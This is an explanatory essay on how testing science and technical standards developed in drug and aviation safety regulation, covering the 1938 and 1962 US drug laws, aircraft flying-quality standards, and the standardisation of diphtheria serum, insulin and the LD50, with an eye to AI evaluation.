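# How testing science and technical standards developed together in strict safety regimes, and whether the same can happen for AI evaluation

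## What makes a safety testing regime strict, and what does it rest on?

In a strict safety regime, a company may not market or use a product until a public authority accepts evidence, largely from tests, that the product is safe enough. Medicines and civil aviation are the best-known cases, and nuclear power and high-risk medical devices are regulated in much the same way. Most other goods can be sold without this approval. A furniture maker, for example, is held responsible for faults after the sale, through recalls and lawsuits.

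In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study of drug regulation, Benamouzig and Carpenter use the term "approval regulation" for a state veto that depends on the results of a required minimum set of experiments. Without the experiments, the authority would have to decide on reputation or guesswork, and companies could ignore the experiments if no veto backed them up. Some people now want AI systems to pass tests before release, as drugs and aircraft do. Whether that could work depends partly on how the older regimes developed tests good enough to decide approval.

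### One drug and one airliner

Suzetrigine, a painkiller that Vertex Pharmaceuticals sells as Journavx, went through the American version of the process. Development starts with laboratory and animal work, which typically takes 2 to 6.5 years according to MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. The developer then sends its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers have 30 days to let human trials begin or to stop them. The trials usually run in three phases, according to the FDA's patient guide *Step 3*. Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, mainly to learn what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 collects more safety data from up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 tests whether the drug works, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. About 70% of drugs get past the first phase, 33% past the second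 and 25 to 30% past the third. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

The same guide asks developers for adequate data from two large controlled trials before they apply to sell a drug. Vertex ran one trial of suzetrigine in patients recovering from abdominal surgery and another in patients recovering from bunion surgery. Both trials were randomized and double-blind, so neither patients nor staff knew who had received the drug. In both, suzetrigine reduced pain more than a placebo did. According to the FDA, which approved the drug in January 2025, the safety data came from 874 participants in these trials and 256 in a further study without a comparison group. AJMC's *Suzetrigine* (2025) reports that results varied between conditions. That variation matters because the FDA approves a drug for a stated use, at a stated dose.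 It approved suzetrigine for moderate to severe acute pain in adults, in 50-milligram tablets.

Boeing introduced the 737 MAX 10 at the Paris air show in 2017 and first flew it in June 2021. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes any new aircraft through seven phases, which it sets out in *How it Works* (2026). After the application, the agency fixes the "certification basis", the list of rules that the design must meet, with special conditions where the design is too novel for the existing rules. The manufacturer then writes a plan for each rule, naming the test, analysis, inspection or simulation that will show compliance. A factory audit follows, then the testing, then a certificate for the design and another for production.

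In November 2023 the FAA judged that the MAX 10 would probably meet its requirements and let the official test flights begin, with its own pilots able to take part. Boeing had already flown the aircraft more than 400 times on its own, according to FlightGlobal's *FAA clears Boeing to start 737 Max 10 certification flights* (2023). The FAA approved the design on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 flights in total, more than 2,000 flight hours and 1,000 hours of ground tests, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. It cleared the MAX 10 for production at the same time, but each aircraft still needs its own airworthiness certificate.

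The two histories differ in what happens when a test reveals a problem. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) describes how the company found rare conditions in which the engine anti-ice system could overheat, changed the system and tested the change. Drug developers can adjust a dose but can rarely fix a flaw in the molecule itself. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), which compares how several industries certify critical systems, draws the same distinction between drug candidates, most of which fail certification, and other fields, which tend to find flaws and fix them.

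In both the drug and aircraft industries, the company does most of the testing. Asked about the biggest myth of clinical trials on Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and co-author of the drug case study, said that some people think the FDA performs them. The FAA goes further and lets a unit inside Boeing do some certification work on its behalf. The FAA announced that it took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, after two MAX 8 crashes, and has since let Boeing resume issuing some. Alp points out in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that aircraft makers may also show compliance by analysis, by inspection or from earlier findings. So a regime can be strict without independent testers, provided that the authority decides what evidence it will accept and can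 check it.

### Law, rule, standard and method

Four kinds of document stand behind such a decision, and people often confuse them.

A legislature passes the law, which gives a named authority the power to block a product. The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 let officials block a new drug on safety grounds, but the FDA notes that the Act did not specify the kinds of tests they should ask for.

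A regulator's rules fill in what the law leaves open, and they bind companies too. One FAA rule, *Inspection and tests* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), requires every applicant to allow any inspection, flight test or ground test the agency needs to judge compliance.

A technical standard is an agreed document that specifies how to measure, test, build or document something. Committees of engineers and scientists, often outside government, write most standards, and using one is voluntary unless a law or a regulator relies on it. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sorts software into five levels by how bad a failure would be and requires more checking at the higher levels. No statute requires companies to follow DO-178C, but in practice they do because the FAA accepts it as one way of meeting the rules. Lohn observes that certification depends on long chains of such documents,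 most of them behind paywalls.

The test method is the written procedure for a single measurement, precise enough for another laboratory to repeat. For a tablet, it might state how much liquid to use, at what temperature, how fast to stir, and when to take the sample.

A legislature can pass a law in a few months, but the layers beneath it, such as agreed test methods, take much longer to develop. If a law requires "testing" before those methods exist, the regulator must improvise or accept whatever each company chooses to submit.

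### When a result deserves trust

Suppose a batch of tablets passes if at least 75% of the drug dissolves within 30 minutes. One laboratory tests the batch three times and gets 79%, 80% and 81%. *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. Here it is good, because the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 1 percentage point.

A second laboratory follows the same written method on the same batch and gets 69, 70 and 71%. It is just as repeatable as the first. But the batch now passes in one building and fails in the other, so the test has poor *reproducibility*, which is how closely results agree between laboratories. Statisticians put the two sources of variation together by adding variances (a variance is the standard deviation squared):

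reproducibility variance = variance within laboratories + variance between laboratories

Here the total variance is 1 plus roughly 50, so the standard deviation is about 7 points, whereas each laboratory alone would have reported 1. Two laboratories are far too few for a good estimate, but the example shows why a single laboratory cannot discover the problem by repeating its own work.

Even when scatter is small, a manufacturer can exploit it by retesting a bad batch until it passes. Suppose the batch's true value is 74% and the test has that same standard deviation of 1 point. If errors are normally distributed, the batch has about a 16% chance of passing any one test and a 58% chance of passing at least one in five. The FDA took the drug manufacturer Barr to court over what it saw as "testing products into compliance", and the ruling changed how manufacturers investigate failed results,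 according to PharmTech's *35th Anniversary Special*. A test method therefore has to specify how many attempts count as well as how to make each one.

*Validity* is whether a test measures, or predicts, the thing that people use it to judge. Suppose both laboratories now agree exactly, reading 80% for batch X and 60% for batch Y. The effect on a patient depends on how much of the drug reaches the blood. If volunteers absorb 50 milligrams from a tablet of either batch, the pass mark of 75% keeps Y off the market for no medical reason, and agreement between the laboratories would not reveal this. Carpenter gives an example from cancer drugs. Regulators sometimes approve these on evidence that tumours shrink, because waiting to see who survives takes years. Such an approval is only as good as the link between tumour size and death. Validity is usually the hardest of the three properties to establish,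 because it needs data on real outcomes, which arrive late.

### Who writes and applies the documents

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| FDA (Food and Drug Administration) | Decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and writes rules and guidance on the evidence |
| EMA (European Medicines Agency) | Evaluates medicines for the European Union; the European Commission then grants the authorisation |
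| ICH (International Council for Harmonisation) | Brings regulators and drug companies together to agree common guidelines on the evidence for new medicines |
| WHO (World Health Organization) | Sets international reference standards, shared samples with an agreed value, for vaccines and other biological medicines |
| OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) | Publishes methods for testing chemicals, and runs the agreement under which countries accept each other's results |
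| FAA (Federal Aviation Administration) | Certifies aircraft designs, factories and individual aircraft in the United States |
| EASA (European Union Aviation Safety Agency) | Certifies aircraft designs for the European Union |
| ICAO (International Civil Aviation Organization) | Sets minimum standards that its member states apply through their own authorities; certifies no aircraft itself |
| RTCA and EUROCAE | Write standards for aircraft electronics and software, often jointly, among them DO-178C |
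| SAE International | Writes engineering standards, including those for analysing the safety of aircraft systems |
| ISO (International Organization for Standardization) | Publishes voluntary standards for almost every industry, including one on how to estimate repeatability and reproducibility |

Only the FDA, the FAA, EASA and the European Commission, which acts on the EMA's advice, can keep a product off a market. The others supply what these authorities rely on.

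### The claim that tests and standards grow in a loop

On one account, these regimes matured through a repeating cycle. A standard makes results from different places comparable, comparable results expose faults in the test, and experts revise the standard, which makes the next results more comparable still. In the tablet example, suppose the first written method fixes the liquid and the temperature but not the stirring speed. Because everything else is the same, the two laboratories can trace their 10-point gap to the stirring. The next edition fixes the speed, and the gap shrinks to 2 points. Only then, when differences between laboratories no longer hide a difference between batches X and Y, could anybody notice that the readings are a poor guide to what reaches the blood. International coordination would speed up this cycle by adding laboratories, and reports of accidents and side effects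 would add failures that the tests had missed.

The idea that testing science and standards improve each other in a loop may be wrong or only partly right. Benamouzig and Carpenter trace drug regulation to scientific innovation, public and commercial demand for information about products, and political pressure after critical episodes. The loop explains the first of these better than the other two. Carpenter also argues that without the FDA's veto, companies would run fewer randomised trials and the evidence would be weaker. If so, the veto helped produce the science, and the loop may work slowly in a field without one. Dated cases in which a comparison between laboratories led to a revised standard would support the loop account. Standards that stayed the same for decades despite known faults, or that changed only after people had died, would count against it.

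### Microsoft's comparison of eight sectors

Microsoft's white paper *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) is a recent source of the question. It draws on eight case studies by outside experts, which the company began gathering in December 2024. They cover civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals.

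Microsoft contrasts the strict pre-deployment testing used in aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals with the more adaptive arrangements used in cybersecurity and bank stress testing, which estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical recession. Strict testing gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing are more adaptive because what they test depends on changing conditions. Test results in these two fields mainly inform people about risk and less often trigger enforcement. The experts also warned that early choices in designing a regime are hard to undo.

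Regimes that emphasize testing either before or after release seem to neglect the other stage. In the closing episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the company's policy director, Amanda Craig Deckard, said that drug companies do not always carry out the studies required of them after approval, partly because the incentives are tied to approval and regulators have limited resources. Software had little testing before sale, and companies began paying outsiders who report security flaws.

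The contrast is one of degree, though. Since 2020 the US Federal Reserve has used stress test results to set part of the capital that large banks must hold, which is enforcement in the ordinary sense. Strict regimes also apply to products already in use. For example, the rules that came with the MAX 10's approval require operators to fit new cockpit protections to existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

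Microsoft concludes that AI testing needs rigour in defining what to measure, standardised methods, and results that people can interpret when they make decisions. The first is close to validity, and the second covers repeatability and reproducibility. Microsoft develops and sells AI, so a strict regime would bind it, and it acknowledges on its project page, *AI Testing and Evaluation*, that this work has shaped its contributions to public policy discussions. Its account of its own practice, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), lists "adaptive governance" among its priorities. A finding that strict regimes are slow and costly suits Microsoft, though it may still be true. The case studies deserve more weight than Microsoft's summary of them, because outside authors wrote them and at least one, Carpenter, makes a strong argument for the veto.

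## Did disasters create these regimes, or was the science already there?

Many histories of safety regulation begin with a disaster: people die, newspapers report it, and the legislature passes a law. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013) says that the FDA's role in regulating new medicines "was born out of tragedy". *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) notes that such claims have become a commonplace among scholars.

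A disaster could affect when a law passes or what it requires. The second effect matters more here. If disasters supply the requirements, an industry without good tests can expect to acquire them after its first catastrophe. But if the requirements come from methods scientists already use, a catastrophe in that industry would produce a law with few good tests to support it.

### Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

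In 1937 American companies could sell a new drug without testing whether it was safe. Doctors had used sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, safely as a tablet and a powder when a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported demand for a liquid version. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill shipped 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" that September. Officials recovered all but about six gallons, but the elixir killed 105 people, 34 of them children, by Akst's count.

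An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and Massengill's did not, so the FDA could charge the company with misbranding and seize the bottles. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to act.

The science that could have prevented the poisoning already existed. Ballentine writes that a few simple animal tests would have shown the danger, and that medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. Manufacturers in several countries have since made the same mistake with it. The American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison soon after receiving the first reports of deaths. The FDA had set up a pharmacology division in 1935, and its staff studied the toxicity of substances such as the lead and arsenic that sprays left on fruit.

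Most of a new law had also been worked out before the deaths. Congress had held hearings on replacing the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act since December 1933. *Part II*, a chapter of FDA's official history, lists changes the agency was already seeking, including a ban on false therapeutic claims and a clear right to inspect factories. Ballentine says the parties had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but the bill was stuck. It became law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

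Accounts differ on whether the deaths also led to the most important provision, the requirement to show that a drug is safe before selling it. Ballentine writes that Congress added it to prevent more such tragedies. Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, says it appeared with little discussion soon after the deaths. In an Asterisk review of Carpenter's history of the agency, a former FDA employee says the FDA had been pushing for the power to approve drugs for some time. These accounts are compatible if officials wanted the power but could not get it into the bill until people had died.

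The Act required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show that a drug was safe. It named no particular tests, so it relied on whatever toxicologists and doctors already knew how to do. It was also weaker than today's system, because a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not respond within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180.

### Methods without a law

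Junod argues that disasters enlarged the FDA's authority but that the methods for judging drugs "did not accelerate in tandem". Those methods advanced mostly outside the agency. From 1905 the American Medical Association ran a council that assessed drugs and gave approved ones a seal, which companies needed in order to advertise in its journal. The council wanted to rely on clinical studies, but it lacked the money to run them and the authority to require them. From the 1920s researchers also ran "cooperative investigations", which applied one standard evaluation to hundreds of patients because doctors working alone made too many errors.

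The best-known advance came out of a shortage. After the Second World War the British government could not afford enough streptomycin, a new antibiotic, for everyone with tuberculosis. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues could therefore justify assigning patients to the drug at random. The Medical Research Council published the results in the *British Medical Journal* in 1948. All 107 patients in the trial rested in bed, the usual treatment, and 55 also received streptomycin. After six months, 4 of those 55 had died, compared with 14 of the other 52. The specialists who read the chest X-rays did not know which patients had received the drug, so their hopes could not affect their readings. American researchers had ample supplies of streptomycin and, as Junod notes, treated their patients better but got less conclusive data.

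Carpenter's 2010 book *Reputation and Power* argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main force behind both drug laws, and that they used each crisis to get powers they already wanted. He rejects the idea that "catastrophe itself is the mother of U.S. pharmaceutical policy". Newspapers gave the sulfanilamide deaths limited coverage at first, and most of the victims were African-American men. Public sympathy grew after a government report described the death of a young white girl. Carpenter also credits the FDA with "conceptual power", meaning its officials decided what words such as "safety" and "efficacy" meant in practice. According to Asterisk, he thinks this mattered more than the power to order recalls or block a drug.

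Several episodes suggest that officials used the concepts before Congress wrote them into law. In the mid-1930s the FDA tried to stop sales of Banbar, a horsetail and milk sugar "cure" for diabetes. The maker produced grateful letters from customers, and officials matched a sample of them with death certificates showing the writers had died of diabetes. The FDA lost because the law required proof that the seller intended fraud. Around the time of the Second World War, FDA scientists published an outline of how to design a clinical trial and analyse its data, with a disclaimer that it was "a pattern, and not a regulation".

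A later case comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973). Hynson had applied to sell Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and threatened miscarriage. The FDA told the company that its studies were not well enough controlled to support its claims, but had to let the drug onto the market in 1953 because the 1938 Act covered only safety. Agency reviewers were therefore applying the idea of a well-controlled study nine years before it became law. They could sometimes act on it. According to *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, the FDA considered effectiveness when it judged safety, and Junod adds that it kept many worthless cancer and diabetes treatments off the market by calling them unsafe.

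Still, Carpenter's argument needs some qualification. Bradford Hill, the medical association's council and university pharmacologists developed much of the method, and Junod writes that the FDA did not use its authority over experimental drugs to regulate trials until 1961. The agency's contribution was to require companies to use methods that others had developed.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

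Thalidomide was a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere from the late 1950s. In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, was not satisfied with the safety data and kept asking for more. Meanwhile, Merrell distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 American patients on an experimental basis. By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked it to birth defects in which hands or feet grew directly from the shoulders or hips. By common estimates, more than 10,000 children were affected worldwide, and about 40% of them died around the time of birth. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States.

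The law that followed began with an investigation of drug prices by Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee. From 1960, the subcommittee heard witnesses on how companies tested their products. The federal court ruling in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (Latchum, 1970) quotes several of them. Louis Goodman, a co-author of the leading pharmacology textbook, complained of a "welter of anecdotal case reports and uncontrolled clinical studies" in the companies' submissions. Harry Dowling, of the University of Illinois, explained placebo effects and double-blinding. The president of Eli Lilly, who also chaired the manufacturers' association, supported the principle that companies should submit substantial evidence of a drug's effects before selling it.

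In June 1962 the bill was close to failing. The Kennedy administration and the industry had offered a version without Kefauver's proposals on patents, and he had disowned it. In July Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. Carpenter calls the story "a carefully timed leak", because Kefauver's subcommittee had given Mintz the details. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments on 10 October.

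The amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug works as its maker claims. They also replaced automatic clearance with a required FDA decision, gave the agency more control over experimental drugs, and applied the effectiveness test to most drugs it had cleared since 1938.

The main new requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, because a good trial in people with insomnia would have shown that it was an effective sedative. The disaster concerned safety, which the 1938 Act already covered, and Kelsey had used that Act to keep the drug off the market. After the outcry, Congress passed the reform it was already considering, without restoring Kefauver's patent proposals. Scientists had been arguing for the reform's central idea for years.

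But the disaster did affect the wording. The bill that the Senate committee approved on 19 July mentioned "substantial evidence" without defining it. Kennedy called this inadequate, and the committee, by then concerned about thalidomide, reconsidered. It defined the term as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. Without this definition, companies would have had a much better case for relying on the opinions of doctors who liked their drugs.

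### Reviewing the old drugs

The FDA now had to judge the effectiveness of thousands of products that it had cleared for safety alone. Its staff were fully occupied with new applications, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to do a first assessment. An order reprinted in the Academy's *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966* gave companies 60 days to send their material, including five to ten key references for each drug. According to the Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*, 180 specialists worked in thirty panels, each covering one type of drug. They used these submissions, further evidence they requested from the companies, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged each claim separately, so a drug with four uses on its label received four verdicts.

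The panels examined about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs, by the U.S. Supreme Court's count (the FDA puts the number of drugs at more than 3,400). They found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence and that only 434 drugs, about one in nine, were effective for everything their makers claimed. According to Latchum, the panels called only about 7% of products ineffective and put most in categories such as "probably effective" and "possibly effective". The two sets of figures are presumably consistent because a "possibly effective" claim still counted as unsupported.

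Freis (1970), in *Cardiovascular Drugs*, describes what two of the panels found when they reviewed about 300 heart and blood pressure products. More than twenty years after the streptomycin trial, several categories of drug had no well-designed controlled trials, and some claims rested on a few testimonials. Companies sold long-acting nitrites to prevent the chest pain of angina, but in one careful study half of the patients on placebo reported fewer attacks, and none of the long-acting oral drugs did better. The evidence was good or excellent for heart drugs such as digitalis and for many blood pressure drugs and diuretics. Where trials were missing, the panels relied on published reports and their own clinical experience, so part of the review rested on the kind of judgement that Congress wanted to replace.

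The FDA then had to act on the results. Around 1970 Time magazine reported that the agency wanted 369 products off the market and that some companies were fighting it in court. By 1984 it had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as ineffective, and had not finished with the other 167. Under FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, a drug counts as effective if it works for at least one of the uses on its label. The agency issued a final decision on one group of hormone tablets in May 2026. Five proceedings are still open, and the drugs in them may stay on sale.

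### What "adequate and well-controlled" came to mean

Congress put the phrase into law in 1962 but did not spell out what such a study had to contain. The FDA did so only when the review made it necessary. It had twice tried to remove antibiotics from the market without first dealing with the companies' objections, and suffered setbacks both times. In September 1969 it issued rules describing the evidence it would accept, but a court struck them down because the agency had not asked for comments first. The FDA then published a draft in February 1970, took comments and issued the final version on 8 May.

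Under the 1970 rules, a study needed a written plan that stated its objective and a sound way of choosing patients. The researchers had to explain how they made their observations and limited bias, compare the drug with a control, and summarise their analysis, including any statistics. The control could be a placebo, no treatment, another active drug or, in some cases, records of how the disease had gone in earlier patients. The drug had to be standardised in identity, strength, quality and purity, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the results applied to the tablets patients would later buy. An uncontrolled study could support a controlled one but could not be the only basis for a claim. The FDA would not consider isolated case reports.

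Each requirement guards against a particular kind of error. The current version, FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, says a trial's purpose is to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as a disease that improves on its own, the placebo effect and biased observation. The angina study shows why. If half of the patients on placebo report fewer attacks, a company that gives its drug to a hundred patients and hears that fifty feel better has learned almost nothing about whether the drug works.

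The manufacturers' association sued, but its objections were mostly not scientific. It appeared to accept that the criteria were sound for entirely new drugs, but it wanted them to be only guidelines. It also asked for a lower standard for older products, partly because there were too few qualified investigators to retest them all. Latchum rejected the association's reading of the law in October 1970. In 1973 the Supreme Court noted that nobody in the case before it disputed that the rules expressed "well established principles of scientific investigation".

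### Flying qualities

In aviation, engineers developed one standard without a disaster prompting them. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, describes this in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In 1918 pilots could say that one aeroplane was pleasant to fly and another tiring or treacherous, but a designer could not turn such remarks into a design. Engineers did not even agree on how stable an aeroplane should be.

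In 1919 Edward Warner and Frederick Norton, working for the government's aeronautical research committee, NACA, began to measure how far a pilot had to move the elevator and how hard he had to push or pull the stick to hold a given speed. The elevator is the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. Over the next two decades NACA engineers improved the recording instruments, and test pilots learned to fly set manoeuvres and describe what they felt in consistent terms.

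In 1935 Warner wrote a list of required flying qualities for a new Douglas airliner, partly by educated guesswork. NACA engineers, first Hartley Soulé and then Robert Gilruth, tested such requirements on real aircraft and compared the measurements with pilots' opinions. Some guesses were wrong. Warner had set a requirement for the slow rise and fall an aeroplane can go through when the pilot leaves the controls alone. Engineers could measure this repeatably, but the measurement was not valid because it had little to do with whether pilots found an aeroplane easy to fly. Gilruth therefore left it out.

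One quantity that survived is stick force per g, the extra pull needed for each additional unit of acceleration in a turn or pull-up, where one g is the ordinary force of gravity. Too much force tires the pilot, and too little lets him overload the wings by accident. Gilruth's report, which NACA published in 1943, set a maximum of 6 pounds per g for fighters and 50 for transports and heavy bombers. It also called for a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest load the aircraft was allowed to bear. A fighter with a limit of 7 g is already at 1 g in level flight, so the pilot can add 6 more. At 5.5 pounds per g, reaching the limit takes 33 pounds, which is acceptable. At 4 pounds per g it takes only 24, so the design would fail.

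By 1943 the US Army and Navy had based their specifications on this work. No single accident prompted it, though accidents did reshape aircraft testing later, most famously the Comet airliner crashes of 1954. The pressure came from airlines and the armed forces, which wanted better aircraft and could refuse to buy bad ones. The case therefore shows that a technical standard can develop without a disaster, but not that a legal veto can. American aircraft certification is better evidence about legal vetoes. Congress created it in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, partly because the aviation industry asked for federal safety rules to win public confidence.

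### Timing and content

Disasters explain the timing of the 1938 and 1962 American drug laws well. Both bills had stalled, then passed within months of a scandal. Existing methods explain much of what the laws required, and the best evidence for this is the long gap between them. Controlled trials improved greatly during that time while the law on drug approval barely changed, and the 1962 amendments then required what the best researchers were already doing.

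This division does not always hold. The duty to show safety before sale may have entered the 1938 bill only because of the deaths, and the 1962 definition of "substantial evidence" came after the thalidomide scandal. In both cases the disaster made the law stricter but did not supply the methods.

Thalidomide also changed the content of drug testing, because it revealed a kind of harm that existing tests were not designed to find. Before 1962, companies did not routinely test for harm to unborn animals in a way that would have caught thalidomide's effects. In 1966 the FDA issued guidelines for reproduction studies, which included giving the drug to pregnant animals of more than one species. The choice of species matters because thalidomide causes limb defects in rabbits but usually not in rats.

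The science was only partly in place before the law changed. A few research groups could run a good controlled trial in 1948, but the review of older drugs showed that few companies had done so by 1962. The amendments and the 1970 rules changed that by making controlled trials a condition of sale.

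## How did different laboratories come to get the same result?

The FDA's 1970 rules required companies to test a drug of standardised strength. Chemists can standardise a pure chemical by weighing it. But diphtheria serum, insulin and other early medicines made from animals were mixtures, and nobody could separate out the active ingredient. Laboratories could measure their strength only by injecting them into animals and observing the effect. Animals vary in their response, so two laboratories could test the same bottle and get different strengths.

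### Diphtheria serum

In the 1890s diphtheria killed about 60,000 children a year in Germany (Hüntelmann, 2007, *Diphtheria serum and serotherapy*). The bacteria release a toxin, and a horse given slowly increasing doses of it makes an antidote, called antitoxin, in its blood. When Berlin hospitals gave antitoxin serum to 220 children in spring 1894, 23.6% died, compared with more than half before.

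The strength of the serum was hard to control. It rose and then fell while the horse was being treated, so workers had to collect the serum at its peak. The toxin they injected also varied with the strain of bacteria, the broth and the temperature. Paul Ehrlich, a colleague of the serum's inventor Emil Behring, tested the first serum from the company Schering and found it weaker than the label claimed.

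German officials were still embarrassed by tuberculin, a supposed cure for tuberculosis. Several patients had died after receiving it in 1890–91. From 1 April 1895 officials allowed pharmacies to sell only serum that a state institute had tested and certified. This was a strict regime in the full sense, and it began more than forty years before the American Act of 1938 and two years before Ehrlich published the method that made the test reliable.

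According to *The Role of Reference Materials*, laboratories measured antitoxin by how much toxin it could neutralise, and Ehrlich traced their conflicting results to differences in the toxin. His solution, published in 1897 in *Die Wertbestimmung des Diphtherieheilserums*, was to keep one serum as a standard and measure the strength of every other serum against it. A laboratory finds how much of its own toxin the standard neutralises, then how much of the new serum neutralises the same amount of toxin. If the toxin has lost half its strength, the laboratory needs twice as much toxin in both tests, and the ratio between the serums stays the same.

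The British pharmacologist Trevan explained in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (1927) why the method was also unusually precise. The technician prepares mixtures each containing about 100 lethal doses of toxin and a different amount of serum, then looks for the one that is just toxic enough to kill a guinea pig. That mixture has about one lethal dose left over, so the serum has neutralised about 99. An error of 20% in judging the last dose therefore changes the result by only about 0.2%. Toxin and antitoxin do not combine quite so neatly, and Trevan put the real error at about 2%. He suspected that this success had made people overrate the accuracy of animal tests in general.

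### Insulin and the Toronto unit

Doctors in Toronto gave a 14-year-old boy with diabetes the first successful insulin treatment in January 1922. According to *Naissance d'une biopolitique des médicaments* (Sinding, 2007), the researchers then needed a unit of dose, which they defined as the amount of extract that lowered a healthy rabbit's blood sugar to a level that usually caused convulsions. Because rabbits' responses varied, the university's insulin committee specified two-kilogram animals that had not eaten for 24 hours and fixed the times for measuring their blood sugar.

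Some patients needed less than one unit, so the committee made the unit smaller, first dividing it by five and later by three. In 1923 it discovered that the American manufacturer, Eli Lilly, had divided by four instead of five, so a Lilly unit contained a quarter more insulin than a Toronto one. Lilly's scientific director, Henry Clowes, explained that insulin could deteriorate in storage, that Lilly's tests gave different results from Toronto's, and that doctors complained about weak insulin but not about strong insulin. The committee made him correct the unit. British producers also had to change their unit, which required expensive changes to their bottling.

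Henry Dale, a physiologist in London who saw himself as Ehrlich's heir, wanted to define the unit of insulin by a dry sample kept under vacuum. He compared the sample to a currency, because each country could go on using whichever animal and method it trusted as long as it measured against the same powder. In July 1923 a League of Nations committee meeting in Edinburgh accepted Toronto's definition and asked the National Institute for Medical Research in London to prepare the powder. Five companies contributed insulin. Tests put the strength at 8.4 to 8.8 units per milligram, and the Toronto committee settled on 8 and recommended that figure to an international conference in Geneva in 1925. The League of Nations Health Organisation's *The Biological standardisation of insulin* (1926) collected the reports on the powder and the unit.

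One unit was now an eighth of a milligram (0.125 mg) of a particular powder. Laboratories still used rabbits or mice to compare other insulin with the powder, but the animals were no longer part of the definition. The modern unit is 0.0347 mg of human insulin, according to *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use*. If the unit has kept its size each time scientists replaced the powder, as Sinding says, only about 28% of the original powder was insulin. The impurities did no harm, because a standard has to be stable and act in the same way as the samples, but it does not have to be pure.

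The powder allowed laboratories to agree, but it could not show what a unit did for a patient. Clowes relied on diabetes specialists for this. They measured how much more carbohydrate a patient could eat per unit of insulin before sugar appeared in the urine, and he trusted their reports more than the animal tests. Patients also wrote to the Toronto researchers about changes in strength between batches.

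Other medicines also needed common standards. Before the First World War, a laboratory in Frankfurt had checked the world's supply of Salvarsan, Ehrlich's drug for syphilis. The war cut other countries off, so they made the drug themselves and developed their own tests, and the standards drifted apart (The Spectator, 1929). The League of Nations brought them back to the Frankfurt standard. *Questions of quality* (Hardy, 2010) describes how the Danish State Serum Institute in Copenhagen became the League's central store for standard serums.

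### Trevan's mice

Laboratories that shared a powder could still disagree. John William Trevan tested insulin for the manufacturer Burroughs Wellcome, and the National Institute for Medical Research rejected some batches that he had passed. According to Gaddum's *John William Trevan* (1957), Trevan later said that neither laboratory had been right, because neither had done an adequate test. He spent several weekends learning statistics from an old encyclopaedia, and the 1927 paper followed.

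Toxicologists then described a poison's strength by its "minimal lethal dose", which implied that one dose would kill all or most animals of a species and a slightly smaller one would kill none. Trevan tested this by injecting more than 300 mice with cocaine. Cocaine is a stable chemical that he could weigh, so most of the variation in the results had to come from the mice. At 0.3 milligrams per 20 grams of body weight, none of 20 mice died. At 0.6 milligrams, 61 of 78 died, and at 0.8 milligrams, all 20 died.

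A laboratory could therefore report almost any dose in this range as the minimal lethal dose, depending on whether it meant the dose that kills an occasional mouse or the dose that kills them all. The second dose was nearly four times the first for cocaine and about twenty times the first for dysentery toxin. Both doses also depend on how many animals a laboratory uses, since a larger group is more likely to include an unusually sensitive or unusually hardy mouse.

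Trevan proposed using the dose that kills half of a large group, which he called the LD50. For cocaine it was 0.49 milligrams. To see why it is easier to pin down, suppose 30 mice receive an unknown dose and 15 die. The number of deaths in such a group varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(30 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.74

Trevan allowed three standard deviations either way and read the matching doses off his curve, which put the true dose between 0.430 and 0.576 milligrams, or from 12% below his best estimate to 18% above it. If all 30 mice die, the experiment cannot distinguish a dose of 0.9 milligrams from one of 90.

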